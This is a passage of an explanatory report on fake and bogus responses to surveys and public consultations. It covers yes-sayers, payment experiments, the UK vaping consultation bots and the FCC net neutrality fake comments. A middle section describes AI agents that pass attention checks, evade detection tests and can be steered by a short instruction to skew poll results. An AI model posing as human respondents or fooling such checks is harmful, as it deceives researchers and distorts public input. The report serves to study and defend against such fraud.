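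The damage from this habit depends on how common the real answer is. The table compares respondents who click at random with those who say yes 90% of the time. It uses the first section's formula for measured support and assumes that a tenth of the answers are bogus.

| True support | Measured with random clickers | Measured with yes-sayers |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| 20% | 23% | 27% |
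| 55% | 54.5% | 58.5% |
| 98% | 93.2% | 97.2% |

The yes-sayers make the rarest view look more than five times as common as it is, because nearly all of their yes answers to it are false. They hardly change the figure for a view that nearly everyone shares.

Bogus respondents probably distorted a poll on the Holocaust. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes an opt-in poll by The Economist and YouGov in which one in five young Americans appeared to think the Holocaust was a myth. UnHerd reports that Pew put the real figure closer to 3%. If bogus respondents agreed with the statement 90% of the time, they would have had to make up about a fifth of the young respondents to produce that gap.

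That share is plausible because bogus respondents often claim to belong to groups that researchers want to reach. In a 2022 opt-in survey, Pew Research Center asked people whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Among those who said they were Hispanic, 24% said yes, compared with 2% of everyone else. These respondents may have claimed to be Hispanic to get past screening questions, or because they also answered yes when asked if they were Hispanic. An organiser who compares how different groups want AI to behave could mistake such bogus answers for a real cultural difference.

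The two-group threshold in Anthropic's 2023 exercise would withstand yes-saying fairly well, because a statement needed about 85% agreement in each group. If a tenth of each group agreed with everything, a statement could pass with about 83% agreement among the honest voters. An exercise that looks for minority concerns has much less protection against yes-saying.

Bogus respondents also favour the first option listed. In Mercer's survey, 43% of respondents chose the option that undocumented immigrants should not be allowed to stay legally when it came first, compared with 34% when it came second. Across 13 questions, order changed the results by an average of 7 percentage points. Removing people who failed a trap question cut this to 3. An organiser can limit the harm by showing the options in random order, which spreads the extra votes among them.

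Random order does not remove every bias. When Pew asked how people had voted in 2024, respondents who said yes to ten or more of 15 ordinary yes-or-no questions favoured Donald Trump over Kamala Harris by 30 points. In an earlier study about the 2020 election, similar respondents favoured Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points. Mercer suggests many of them just name the winner.

The full 2024 sample showed Trump and Harris tied at 48%, within two points of each candidate's actual result. After Pew removed the people who failed a trap question, Harris led by three points. The remaining sample had too many Harris voters, and the bogus answers had offset this. An organiser therefore can't assume the data are clean just because the headline result looks right.

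Mercer compared the trap questions with two other defences. CloudResearch's automated screening flagged nearly half the sample and improved the answers about as much as the traps did. Asking people for their names and addresses, and keeping only those who matched a commercial file of registered voters, made the answers worse. The share of respondents who said yes to ten or more of the 15 questions rose from 7% to 12%.

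Half the sample had refused to give their contact details, and only 3% of those people were heavy yes-sayers. Matching respondents to voter records removed everyone who had refused, along with honest people who were not registered to vote. Some bogus respondents stayed in because their details matched a real voter, possibly someone else. An identity check can fail in the same way if honest people mind it more than cheats do.

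### Whether bigger rewards attract more fraud

Whether a survey pays seems to affect the number of fake accounts more than how much it pays, at least between $5 and $20. The evidence is thin, though. Two experiments randomised payment in some form, but neither randomly assigned people to a paid or unpaid survey and then counted the fake accounts.

In *The Impact of Incentives on Data Collection for Online Surveys*, Sobolewski, Rothschild and Freeman (2024) advertised a ten-minute survey on Instagram to Americans aged 15 to 24. They offered nothing, a $5 gift card or a $15 gift card, randomly assigning three media markets to each offer. The survey began with automatic checks. An analyst then looked for fraud among the completed surveys and found none in 24 unpaid surveys, 7 cases in 149 at $5 and 7 in 155 at $15.

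The two paid fraud rates are almost identical, at 4.7% and 4.5%. The absence of fraud in the unpaid survey is weak evidence, because a survey with a true fraud rate of 4.7% would still have about a one-in-three chance of producing no fraud in 24 responses. The campaigns were also short. The $15 campaign ended after 17 hours, and Sobolewski and colleagues note that fraud usually grows as more people see an advertisement.

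Payment had a much clearer effect on honest participation. The $5 offer brought in 142 apparently genuine responses in 39 hours, nearly six times the 24 that the unpaid survey collected in 60 hours, even though the researchers stopped the paid campaign at about 150 responses. If each group had voted 55% in favour of a proposal, an attacker would have needed 15 fake votes to reverse the paid result but only three to reverse the unpaid one. The analyst caught seven fraudulent responses at $5, too few to reverse the paid result even if all had been counted as votes against.

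Fernandez Lynch, Joffe and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility*, measured how often people lied to qualify for a study. They randomised individuals and offered payment to every group. They invited members of a nationally representative US panel to a short survey on vaccines, and 2,275 people responded. Some could earn the payment only if they said they had received a flu vaccine in the past six months, and others only if they said they had not. A control group received $5 whatever they said, and their answers gave an estimate of the true vaccination rate.

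The table shows the estimated share of ineligible people who lied.

| Payment | Had to report a recent flu vaccine | Had to report no recent flu vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 22.8% | 10.9% |
| $10 | 22.2% | 19.9% |
| $20 | 20.7% | 10.5% |

Paying people only if they gave a particular answer clearly led some to lie, but quadrupling the payment did not lead to more lies. Perhaps most people who would lie on a one-minute survey for $20 would also lie for $5.

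A survey farm can choose among many surveys, so it may favor those that pay best. Ng and colleagues report that incentives that seemed higher than others attracted more fraudulent responses. A small reward does not always prevent fraud, as the National Internet Observatory found with its $1 survey.

The evidence on public and private recruitment is weaker still. In both the family planning surveys that Ennis and colleagues compared and the long COVID survey, the use of a public link and payment never varied independently, so their effects cannot be separated. Oyler, Edgecombe and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Fraud Detection and Prevention in Incentivized Online Surveys*, note that most research on survey fraud concerns open recruitment and far less is known about paid surveys linked to clinics.

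Pew's comparison of survey panels is the best indication that letting anyone join matters. In a 2023 study, 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to at least ten of 16 questions, compared with 1% to 2% in panels of randomly chosen people. Pew did not randomly assign people to the two kinds of panel, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. But a survey farm can open hundreds of accounts on an opt-in panel, which it cannot do on a panel that people can join only by invitation.

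Closed recruitment can also leave people out. Bayliff et al. (2026), in *Who is really participating?*, first used health services and charities to recruit young people for a British study of mental health crises. They worried that relying on these routes would limit the range of people they heard from, and they encountered suspected impostors as they tried to recruit more widely.

Members of a closed panel can still lie. Participants in the flu vaccine experiment each received a single-use password, so they could not easily answer twice, but many still lied once they saw which answer would pay. Hiding the qualifying answer, as Anthropic's screening questions did, makes it harder to lie to qualify.

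## AI systems answering paid surveys

People in survey farms mostly answer by hand, which limits how many surveys they can finish. AI could remove much of that limit. Since late 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether AI has already corrupted paid surveys, but they do not always mean the same kind of AI use. A genuine participant may ask a chatbot for help with a question. Someone may give a survey link to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own, and let it fill in the whole form. Or someone may run agents that hold accounts on a survey platform, pick up surveys and collect the payments without human help. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that running agents inside a platform is far harder than the other two, and that claims about it need separate evidence.

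### Westwood's artificial respondent

The dispute began with an experiment by Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that answers surveys as an invented American, with a new age, income, education and political party each time.

Westwood tested the agent on 20 attention checks, which are questions meant to detect respondents who don't read carefully. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also never claimed to have done something impossible, such as visiting the moon, so Pew's trap questions would probably not have detected it.

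An attacker seeking a particular survey result could steer the agent's answers with a short instruction. Without one, the agent named China as America's main military rival in 86.3% of runs. After Westwood told it never to answer negatively about China, the figure fell to 11.7%. An instruction to favour the Republican party raised its support for a Republican presidential candidate in 2028 from 38.3% to 97.3%, and an instruction to favour the Democrats cut that support to 1%. The mix of party affiliations it reported hardly changed, so an analyst who checked only that mix would have missed the manipulation.

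A small number of AI-generated answers can change a close result. Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential election, which had 1,599 respondents on average. He calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have changed which candidate led. A three-point lead in a poll of that size is 48 people. Putting the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 fake responses. Westwood did not insert responses into any real poll.

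An agent can bias a survey's results even if its operator wants only the payment, because a language model's answers can favor some options without instructions to do so. If half of real people named China as the main rival and a tenth of the answers came from Westwood's uninstructed agent, the measured share would be 53.6%. The agent's answers also tended to confirm researchers' hypotheses. In a repeat of an experiment on support for military strikes, the agent guessed the hypothesis in most runs. The gap between its support for striking a democracy and for striking a non-democracy was 22 points larger than among the original human participants.

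Westwood estimates that the agent costs about five cents per survey to run, while a survey typically pays $1.50. With c = $0.05 and r = $1.50 in the first section's cost model, the operator profits if more than one attempt in 30 passes the checks. But the five cents covers only the language model, and the operator also needs an account. To save time, Westwood collected the answers directly from the model instead of entering them on a survey website. The 99.8% therefore measures how well the agent answered questions, and is little evidence of whether a platform would have noticed it.

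### Getting an agent into a panel

Justin Sulik, who had earlier disputed the claim that bots had overrun MTurk, told the Association for Psychological Science that "just because it's possible doesn't mean that it's common". Leib Litman of CloudResearch likened Westwood's test to taking money from a piggy bank, and likened an attack on a live platform to robbing a bank vault.

Rothschild and colleagues make the same objection, noting that CloudResearch and Prolific, a British company that recruits research participants, keep long-term records of each account's behaviour and devices. An AI agent that passes one survey's checks would still need a believable account history, and many agents working together would have to avoid looking alike.

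Closing fake accounts quickly does more to deter reward-seeking attackers, who want the survey payments, than outcome-seeking attackers, who want to change a poll's result. Suppose, for example, that an account costs $50 and each survey earns $1.45 after the cost of the language model. A reward-seeking attacker needs 35 paid surveys to recover the price of the account, and loses money if the platform closes it before then. An outcome-seeking attacker who wants 52 fake answers in one poll would spend $2,600 on accounts, and would still have changed the result if the platform closed them all the next day.

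The first claim to have found bots on Prolific did not hold up. In early 2026, Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that odd response times in one of their datasets might come from bots. Chetverikov replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that unusual timing does not imply bots. Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted this in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, but still maintain that online studies are at risk.

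Westwood and Samuel Frederick, also responding to Van der Stigchel and colleagues, offered evidence of AI assistance from typing speed and pasting on one platform. They put it at 4.4% and projected that it could inflate an estimate by 2.3 percentage points, according to *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Under the formula for measured support, a 4.4% share can move a result that far only if the AI answers differ from the human ones by about 52 points. That could happen on a question where people are divided and a chatbot nearly always gives the same answer.

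In their reply letter, Rothschild and colleagues object that Westwood and Frederick published neither their questionnaire nor their sampling method. They add that the pair apparently took none of the usual steps to discourage chatbot use, which probably made the 4.4% too high. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code. This is only partly fair, since he released the code that generates and analyses the answers but withheld the scripts that submit them to a survey website.

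Some of these critics have a stake in the argument. Andrew Gordon, who co-wrote the letter, works for Prolific, and David Rothschild used to advise the company. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), which published Westwood's paper, rejected the letter in May 2026, and its authors then posted it themselves. Their demand for evidence from live platforms is still reasonable, and several teams have now collected some.

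### How many AI agents researchers have found

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,200 people through 10 platforms. It flagged 11% to 16% of MTurk responses as automated, and 1% or less on every other platform. Even on MTurk, the flagged responses looked more like those of older scripted bots than those of language models. Differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform were several times larger than the effect of agents or of people getting help from chatbots.

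Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a detector built by Prolific caught all 125 test surveys completed by AI agents and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people. Prolific also paid for the study. Two of the study's authors work for the company and a third has advised it, but the academic authors said it had not paid them. Westwood declined an invitation to take part and objects that nobody outside Prolific can verify the results, because the company has not given external researchers access to the detector.

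The 125 tests ran five agents 25 times each. They show that the detector recognises those agents, but not how well it would work against an attacker who had studied it. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026) notes that nobody has independently validated the platforms' defences against adversaries.

University researchers have since compared seven online survey platforms using their own tests. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first gave 12 AI-detection tests to 211 people in person to find out how often the tests wrongly flag humans. They kept the five that worked best. Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed any of these five, while every commercial agent given simple instructions failed at least one. Across the seven platforms, the failure rate ranged from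 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk.

People who paste in answers from another window can also fail these tests, so the 41% may include them as well as agents. Zhang and colleagues looked for behaviour that differs from a typical human's, and Gordon and colleagues looked for software controlling the survey. The table compares their figures with two measurements of chatbot use.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Prolific | MTurk |
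|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | Responses flagged as automated | 1% or less | 11–16% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Respondents who failed any of five AI tests | 6% | 41% |
| Xu and Malkin | Respondents suspected of writing an answer with a chatbot | under 10% | over 80% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with visible help from ChatGPT | 1% | not studied |

The figures for chatbot-written answers come from a mid-2025 survey of 250 people about drones and privacy, reported in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026). Xu and Malkin looked for signs of chatbot use, such as copying and pasting, but had no way to confirm their suspicions. They found no AI agents taking the survey, but agents were not yet widely available.

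In every comparison, results differ very widely between platforms, and MTurk's are the worst. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so an organiser starting today could not recruit there.

Zhang and colleagues also asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Those who passed the AI tests gave an average rating of 1.04, while those who failed gave 2.47. The ratings from those who failed inflated the MTurk average to 2.33, compared with 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed, the MTurk average dropped to 1.22, and the remaining difference from the in-person group could be due to chance.

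If an organiser surveying the public about AI keeps the suspicious answers, the public will look more tolerant of AI than it is. But some of those answers may come from real participants who use chatbots and sincerely approve of doing so, and deleting all the suspicious answers would remove their genuine opinions along with the fake ones.

### Chatbot help from genuine participants

Estimates of how many real participants use chatbots have varied widely, partly because researchers had to rely on indirect signs or on what people admitted. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, though people also do this without using a chatbot. In a survey of about 800 Prolific users that Stanford Graduate School of Business described in 2024, about a third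 said they had used AI for open-ended questions.

Sehgal and colleagues examined ChatGPT histories that people had donated to an earlier study. They asked donors who used ChatGPT at least once a week for their Prolific records, and 408 supplied usable ones, covering 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026.

The researchers then looked for ChatGPT messages that a participant had sent between starting and finishing a Prolific task, and found some in 1.76% of submissions. A language model classified ChatGPT as having supplied or materially contributed to an answer in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% of the total (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%). In a sample of 100 submissions, the model's classifications matched a human reader's 88% of the time. Misclassification can't have hidden a rate above 1.76%, because only that share of submissions overlapped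 with any ChatGPT messages.

The rate did not rise detectably over more than three years. Participants seem to have consulted ChatGPT about particular questions rather than whole surveys. Two-fifths of the assisted submissions involved a single exchange. In the rest, the time between the first and last messages was typically 29% of the time the person spent on the task.

About 68% of the 408 workers had used ChatGPT at least once, but only 13.5% had its help on 2% or more of their submissions. The heaviest-using 5% of workers, 21 people, accounted for 64% of all assisted submissions. Without them, the overall rate of assisted submissions would fall from 1.00% to 0.40%. These figures imply that even those 21 workers had help on only 5% to 6% of their submissions.

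Sehgal and colleagues also asked 2,500 Prolific workers whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study. Of those asked directly, 11.3% said yes. Others saw lists of statements and reported only how many were true. The statement about AI appeared in only some versions of a list, so the difference between the average counts estimates the share who had used AI without revealing any individual's answer. This method gave 14.2%, and the difference from the direct answers could be due to chance.

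These estimates look low compared with the chat records. About 63% of the workers surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those had used it on a study, the same rate as among the donors, at least 43% of all workers would have done so. The donors may have been unusual, or people may forget using a chatbot once or twice in hundreds of studies. Either way, organisers should not put much trust in an end-of-survey question about whether the participant used AI.

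When a survey collects people's values, what participants use a chatbot for matters more than how often they use it on average, because a chatbot may answer a knowledge question correctly but can't report a participant's own values. In 55.1% of the assisted submissions, ChatGPT supplied an answer that was meant to be subjective or personal, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation. This category includes rating and labeling tasks, which are similar to the ranking of chatbot answers that OpenAI's participants did.

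The 55.1% is a share of assisted submissions only, and corresponds to about 0.55% of all submissions. Sehgal and colleagues do not say how many of the 712,930 tasks asked for opinions, so the rate of assistance among those tasks could be higher or lower than the average.

Answers taken from chatbots cause a particular problem when the survey is about chatbots. In a ranking exercise like OpenAI's, a participant who asks ChatGPT which answer is best and submits its choice is reporting a preference shaped by OpenAI's own training, which the company then counts as a public judgement. If many participants did this, the public would appear to agree with the company more than it does. If 1% did it, or about 10 people in an exercise of 1,000, the result could move by at most one percentage point.

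### Payment for assisted answers

Participants who used ChatGPT were almost always paid. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. For 61 of the assisted submissions, Sehgal and colleagues could see that the instructions had forbidden AI. Sixty of these reached a payment decision, and all 60 were paid. With so few cases, the true rejection rate could still be a few percent, but a risk that small would deter almost no one.

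Organisers may approve chatbot-assisted answers because they can't tell that a chatbot was used. About half of the assisted submissions (52.6%) involved choices, ratings or other answers from a limited set, which contain no wording that could reveal the help. Prolific's optional detector for chatbot help covers only open-ended answers, so it doesn't apply to most of the questions in a vote on AI rules or a ranking of chatbot answers.

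AI assistance was more common on tasks with higher rewards, even after Sehgal and colleagues adjusted for how long the task took. This is only an association, because they did not vary the rewards. Better-paid tasks may also be harder or need more writing, which would give people a reason to use ChatGPT whatever the pay. In the flu vaccine experiment, which assigned payments at random, quadrupling the reward did not lead more people to lie. An organiser therefore can't conclude from the Prolific records that cutting pay would reduce chatbot use, and lower pay could also drive away honest participants.

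Asking people not to use AI is easy, but there is only weak evidence that it works. Xu and Malkin found no suspected chatbot use among 50 Prolific participants who were asked to avoid it. Fewer than 10% of participants who weren't asked had used one, so with groups of 50 the difference could be due to chance. On MTurk, Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting, which reduced chatbot use but made the answers worse.

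### Why a low average does not protect a single exercise

The Prolific records come only from people who volunteered to share their data. Of 2,884 eligible people, only 767 completed the original study and donated their ChatGPT histories, and 425 of those later shared their Prolific records. Someone who ran fake accounts would have had good reason to refuse. The records also cover only one platform and one chatbot. More than three-quarters of the 408 participants used another chatbot more than once a month, and an agent that runs outside ChatGPT would not appear in a ChatGPT history. The data end in February 2026, and Gordon told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting the state of online surveys even a couple of months ahead.

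Even a perfect measurement of a platform's average rate of AI answers would be of little use in detecting a targeted attack, because an attacker chooses which survey to enter. Suppose an organiser recruits 1,000 people to vote on a rule for a chatbot, and 55% of honest participants are in favour. Replacing 91 honest participants with fake ones who vote against the rule would be enough to reverse the result. On a platform that handles a million submissions a year, those 91 would raise the overall rate of AI answers from 1.00% to about 1.01%. The uncertainty in the estimate by Sehgal and colleagues is many times larger than this increase, so their method could not have detected the attack.

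Zhang and colleagues found one AI agent that could probably answer paid surveys. They asked an independent expert, who had full knowledge of their detection tests, to build it. The tests it tried to beat never caught it, but the expert left out one that resembles a CAPTCHA. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent is too slow and expensive to earn money.

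Attackers who want the survey payment would lose $5.23 on every survey, but an attacker who wants to sway the result could place 91 fake votes for about $476, plus the cost of the accounts and of building the agent. A company hoping for looser rules on its product might consider that cheap. Organisers can make the attack harder by changing their tests, since agents whose designers had not seen the tests failed every time.

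The way a platform fills places also affects how many accounts an attacker needs. Prolific has about 102,000 active workers in the United States. If an organiser drew its 1,000 participants from them at random, an attacker would need to add roughly 10,200 accounts to expect 91 of the places. But if places go to whoever responds first, 91 accounts that are always online might be enough.

The survey of 2,500 workers suggests that responding quickly matters on Prolific. British workers made up 71% of the sample but only 32% of the active workers in the three countries the survey covered. Sehgal and colleagues attribute this partly to the survey opening during the British morning. An organiser could reduce the advantage of accounts that are always available by opening places in small batches at different times of day, or by inviting people at random.

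Sehgal and colleagues recommend that platforms combine warning signs about each worker across many studies, because a few people account for most of the chatbot use. This should work well against participants who return for more money. It would be much less effective against an attacker who buys established accounts with clean records and uses each for a single vote.

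## Fake responses to government consultations

Government consultations usually let anyone comment on a proposal but don't pay them, so survey farms have no reason to respond. Two consultations still received huge numbers of fake responses. The British health department classed about three-quarters of the responses to its 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping as automated. In 2017, the US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), received nearly 18 million fake comments on a plan to repeal its net neutrality rules. Neither body paid for responses, so whoever was behind the fakes probably wanted to influence the result.

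### The UK consultation on smoking and vaping

In late 2023, the UK government held an eight-week consultation on whether to ban shops from ever selling tobacco to people born in 2009 or later, and on how to stop children vaping. The online form had tick-box questions and 27 optional text boxes. According to the government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), the consultation drew 118,756 responses. The health department classed 90,835 of them as bot responses and analysed the other 27,921.

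Writing in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026, Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath examined the rejected responses. The news site Bot Mutiny reports their findings in *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026). Of the 90,835 rejected responses, 90,833 skipped all but three questions, and more than 99.9% of this group opposed restricting disposable vapes. If the department had counted every response, 81.3% would have opposed the restrictions, whereas 79.6% of the remaining responses supported them.

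Among the accepted responses, 18% opposed restrictions, so supporters led by about 17,200 people, assuming everyone answered the question. Slightly more than 17,200 fake responses would have put opponents ahead, and the sender submitted over five times that number. The department noticed that many responses were duplicates that arrived in rapid succession from a few internet addresses. Their data also didn't match the route a person takes when filling in the form by hand.

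A smaller attack would have been harder to spot, and it could have affected the result on a closer question. On whether to restrict vape flavours, 51% of accepted responses disagreed and 47% agreed, a gap of about 1,100 responses. The department rejected only responses it had "unambiguously identified" as automated. If about 1,100 of the accepted responses were fakes opposing flavour restrictions, the real respondents were evenly split. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published figures aren't enough to rule it out.

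The ban on disposable vapes went ahead. Even a successful attack might not have changed the policy, because the government did not treat the consultation as a vote. It announced that it would seek powers to restrict flavours even though a narrow majority opposed this. It also set aside the views of 307 respondents who disclosed links to the tobacco industry, citing a treaty that requires it to protect health policy from the industry's interests.

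### Who sent the UK responses

The evidence does not establish that AI produced the rejected responses, although *The Guardian* and Bowthorpe (2026), in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, described the senders as AI bots. The responses contained no free text, and a simple script can tick the same boxes 90,000 times. Maani and Gilmore call the responses automated but do not say what technology produced them.

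Bot Mutiny also could not check the department's classification. It reports that the department refused a request for all the responses because of the cost, then refused a narrower one under legal exemptions that cover national security and law enforcement. The department eventually released a summary table and a file of the answers, without the technical data that might show where they came from. The answers fit the department's explanation well, since 90,833 people are unlikely to have skipped the same questions independently. But some of them may have come from real people who followed a campaign link, answered the question about disposable vapes and left.

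The sender remains unknown. Maani and Gilmore think the pattern suggests a coordinated campaign and compare it with the tobacco industry's past efforts to influence consultations. Their example is an earlier British consultation on plain cigarette packaging, in which 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns. Those responses were not necessarily fake, because real people can sign a campaign's prepared letter.

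There is also weak evidence against blaming tobacco companies. The UK government reported that, of the respondents who disclosed links to the tobacco industry and answered the question, 64% supported restrictions on disposable vapes. Companies that sell disposable vapes had a more direct reason to oppose the restrictions, but nothing published connects them to the attack either. The form did not ask whether respondents had links to the vaping industry.

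AI did write responses to a later European Union consultation on tobacco. The campaign group Génération Sans Tabac says in *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* that nearly all of these came from a tool developed by Philip Morris International. The company promoted the tool through emails to customers and posters in tobacconists' shops, with its name only in small print. In DutchNews.nl's *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules*, the company calls the campaign "a legitimate contribution" and denies steering the responses. Dutch lung specialists complained that the tool helped people argue against regulation but not for it.

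If real customers used the tool, a test for bots or people responding more than once would not have caught their responses. The organiser would have to decide whether text from a company's software still expresses the view of the person who submitted it.

### The net neutrality comments

Net neutrality rules stopped American internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more to reach customers faster. When the FCC proposed repealing the rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General investigated the comments and published a report in 2021. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, gives the report's estimates of where the fake comments came from.

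| Source of the fake comments | Number | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by the broadband industry | over 8.5 million | for repeal |
| One 19-year-old in California | over 7.7 million | against repeal |
| Unknown | over 1.6 million | against repeal |

The industry campaign cost $4.2 million. According to Capacity Media, the 19-year-old college student used automated software to produce almost as many comments. The total number of fake comments is therefore a poor measure of how many people or how much money was behind each side.

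According to its internal documents, the campaign aimed to give the FCC chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. For this, it only had to make support look widespread, not outnumber the opposing comments. The FCC repealed the rules, but this does not show that the fake comments worked, because Pai had already been moving toward repeal.

### Why marketing firms invented supporters

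Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, organised the industry campaign, which was supposed to recruit real people. According to Arbel, the campaign hired lead generators, firms that collect and sell people's contact details, to find people who would agree to have a comment submitted in their names.

Several firms copied names instead. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* describes a chain of subcontractors that ran from Broadband for America through a political consultancy and a second company to a little-known Californian advertising firm, which BuzzFeed News identifies as LCX Digital. The firm claimed that its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to comment, but none of them had agreed. It took about 1.4 million names from a stolen database posted online. Most of the rest came from comments it had supplied for a different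 FCC proceeding a year earlier.

In the first section's cost model, r is what an attacker receives for each response that counts. The FCC paid nothing, but r was still above zero because the industry campaign paid the firms. The campaign wanted to influence the result, while the firms only had to deliver names. According to the Attorney General, the firms turned to fraud "in order to meet their goals". A firm paid for each comment, or for reaching a target number, earns as much from a copied name as from a real supporter, and the copied name costs it almost nothing.

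The campaign's budget made honest recruitment difficult. The companies in the chain had to share an average of about 49 cents per fake comment. Giving a $5 gift card to each of 8.5 million people would have cost $42.5 million, ten times the whole budget. A prize draw would have been cheaper, but the firms would still have had to pay for advertising. A client who sees such a low price should ask how the firm is finding people.

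The Attorney General criticised the campaign's organisers for ignoring warning signs, but found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud" and concluded that they had not broken New York law. Three of the marketing firms settled in 2021 for a total of $4.4 million in penalties, which Law & Crime breaks down by firm. Three more, including LCX, settled in 2023 for $615,000, according to Insurance Journal's *3 Companies Fined for Millions of Fake Comments to FCC* (2023). IT World Canada's *Three firms fined for fabricating comments on net neutrality* reports over 2.4 million false comments from those three.

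| Firm | Fake comments | Settlement | Settlement per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 4.8 million | $3.7 million | 77 cents |
| React2Media | 329,000 | $550,000 | $1.67 |
| Opt-Intelligence | 250,000 | $150,000 | 60 cents |
| LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient | 2.4 million | $615,000 | 26 cents |

For each fake comment, the firms that settled in 2023 paid a penalty of about half what the campaign had spent on average. If they received close to that average, they would have made a profit even after the penalty, though they may have received less because other companies in the chain took a share. The settlement came six years after the comments, and a firm deciding whether to cheat would also have had to consider the chance of never being caught.

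An AI developer could create the same problem by paying recruiters for each participant, even if the participants are unpaid. The survey companies Op4G and Slice had a similar incentive, and US prosecutors accuse their staff of selling invented data.

One safeguard is for the organiser to contact a random sample of the people a recruiter claims to have signed up, and to hold back part of the fee until they confirm that they agreed. If the recruiter had copied one name in 20 without permission and everyone contacted replied, a sample of 100 would have a 99% chance of including at least one person who never agreed. Many people would not reply, so the organiser would need a larger sample. The organiser should also obtain contact details independently, because a dishonest recruiter could supply email addresses it controls.

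### How investigators found the fakes

The UK health department detected the fakes using technical records that only it held. It removed them and published the results within ten weeks of the consultation closing. In the United States, journalists and data scientists found many of the fakes in the FCC's public records, and the full investigation took years.

Repeated text was the first clue that some comments on the net neutrality rules were fake. In May 2017, the data scientist Jeffrey Fossett found the same comment against the rules 440,000 times, apparently submitted under the names of real people from hacked email lists. It made up almost 40% of all comments at that point. Fossett estimated that 97% of the rest supported the rules (Pressman, 2017, *Turns Out Almost All Non-Spam Net Neutrality Comments Support Rules*). But the final record also contained more than nine million fake comments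 supporting the rules, so removing the fakes on only one side would still have produced a misleading count.

Searching for identical text also misses comments that a program has reworded. In November 2017, Fortune (2017) reported that Jeff Kao had identified 1.3 million computer-generated comments, using software that could recognise similar language as well as exact copies. Jeremy Singer-Vine of BuzzFeed News then found that most of these belonged to a batch of 1.9 million that a single account had uploaded. Singer-Vine told the Center for Public Integrity that 94% of the email addresses in one such batch belonged to victims of the same data breach.

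The single account did not prove fraud, because an honest campaign group may also upload its supporters' comments together. The match with the stolen database was much stronger evidence. In a 2019 investigation, BuzzFeed News used it, along with court records, business filings and interviews, to trace about 1.5 million comments to LCX and another firm, Media Bridge. The Attorney General later obtained the campaign's internal documents, which no analysis of the comments could have revealed.

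The FCC had repealed the rules long before investigators identified the firms. The British department acted before the government made its decision, but outsiders still can't verify its work or say who was responsible.

Maani and Gilmore recommend stronger screening and questions about conflicts of interest. A CAPTCHA or a limit on responses from each internet address might have stopped the script that ticked three boxes. Neither would reliably stop a firm that submits a list of real people's names through a channel meant for campaign groups. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told *The Guardian* that every barrier to bots also makes it harder for real people to take part.

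Publishing more data would help outsiders find fraud without making it harder to take part. The FCC's public records made the American investigations possible, but they also exposed commenters' personal details, and similar exposure could discourage people from answering sensitive questions about AI. An organiser could replace each IP address with a random code before publishing the answers. Outsiders could then see that thousands of identical responses came from the same address without learning who sent them. But they could not check email addresses against stolen databases, so the organiser would have to do that itself or give an independent auditor access.

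## Idena's payments for proving one is human

A test that only people can pass would have stopped the script that flooded the British smoking consultation. Idena, a blockchain (a shared record that many computers maintain without a central operator) launched in August 2019, gives its users such a test and pays those who pass. Its founders wanted every verified person to have one account, one vote and an equal reward. The test apparently kept out the bots that existed at the time, but some people hired others to take it and controlled the resulting accounts themselves.

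*Compressed to 0*, by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, reconstructs Idena's history from August 2019 to May 2022 using its public transactions and messages from operators. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and both Nikulin and Berman hold its tokens. Ohlhaver holds none. These interests are a reason for more caution about the paper's claims that Idena's puzzles kept out bots and that its rules stopped people from selling accounts, since both claims are favorable to the project. They are no reason to doubt the main finding, which is unfavorable to it.

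### A test that everyone takes at once

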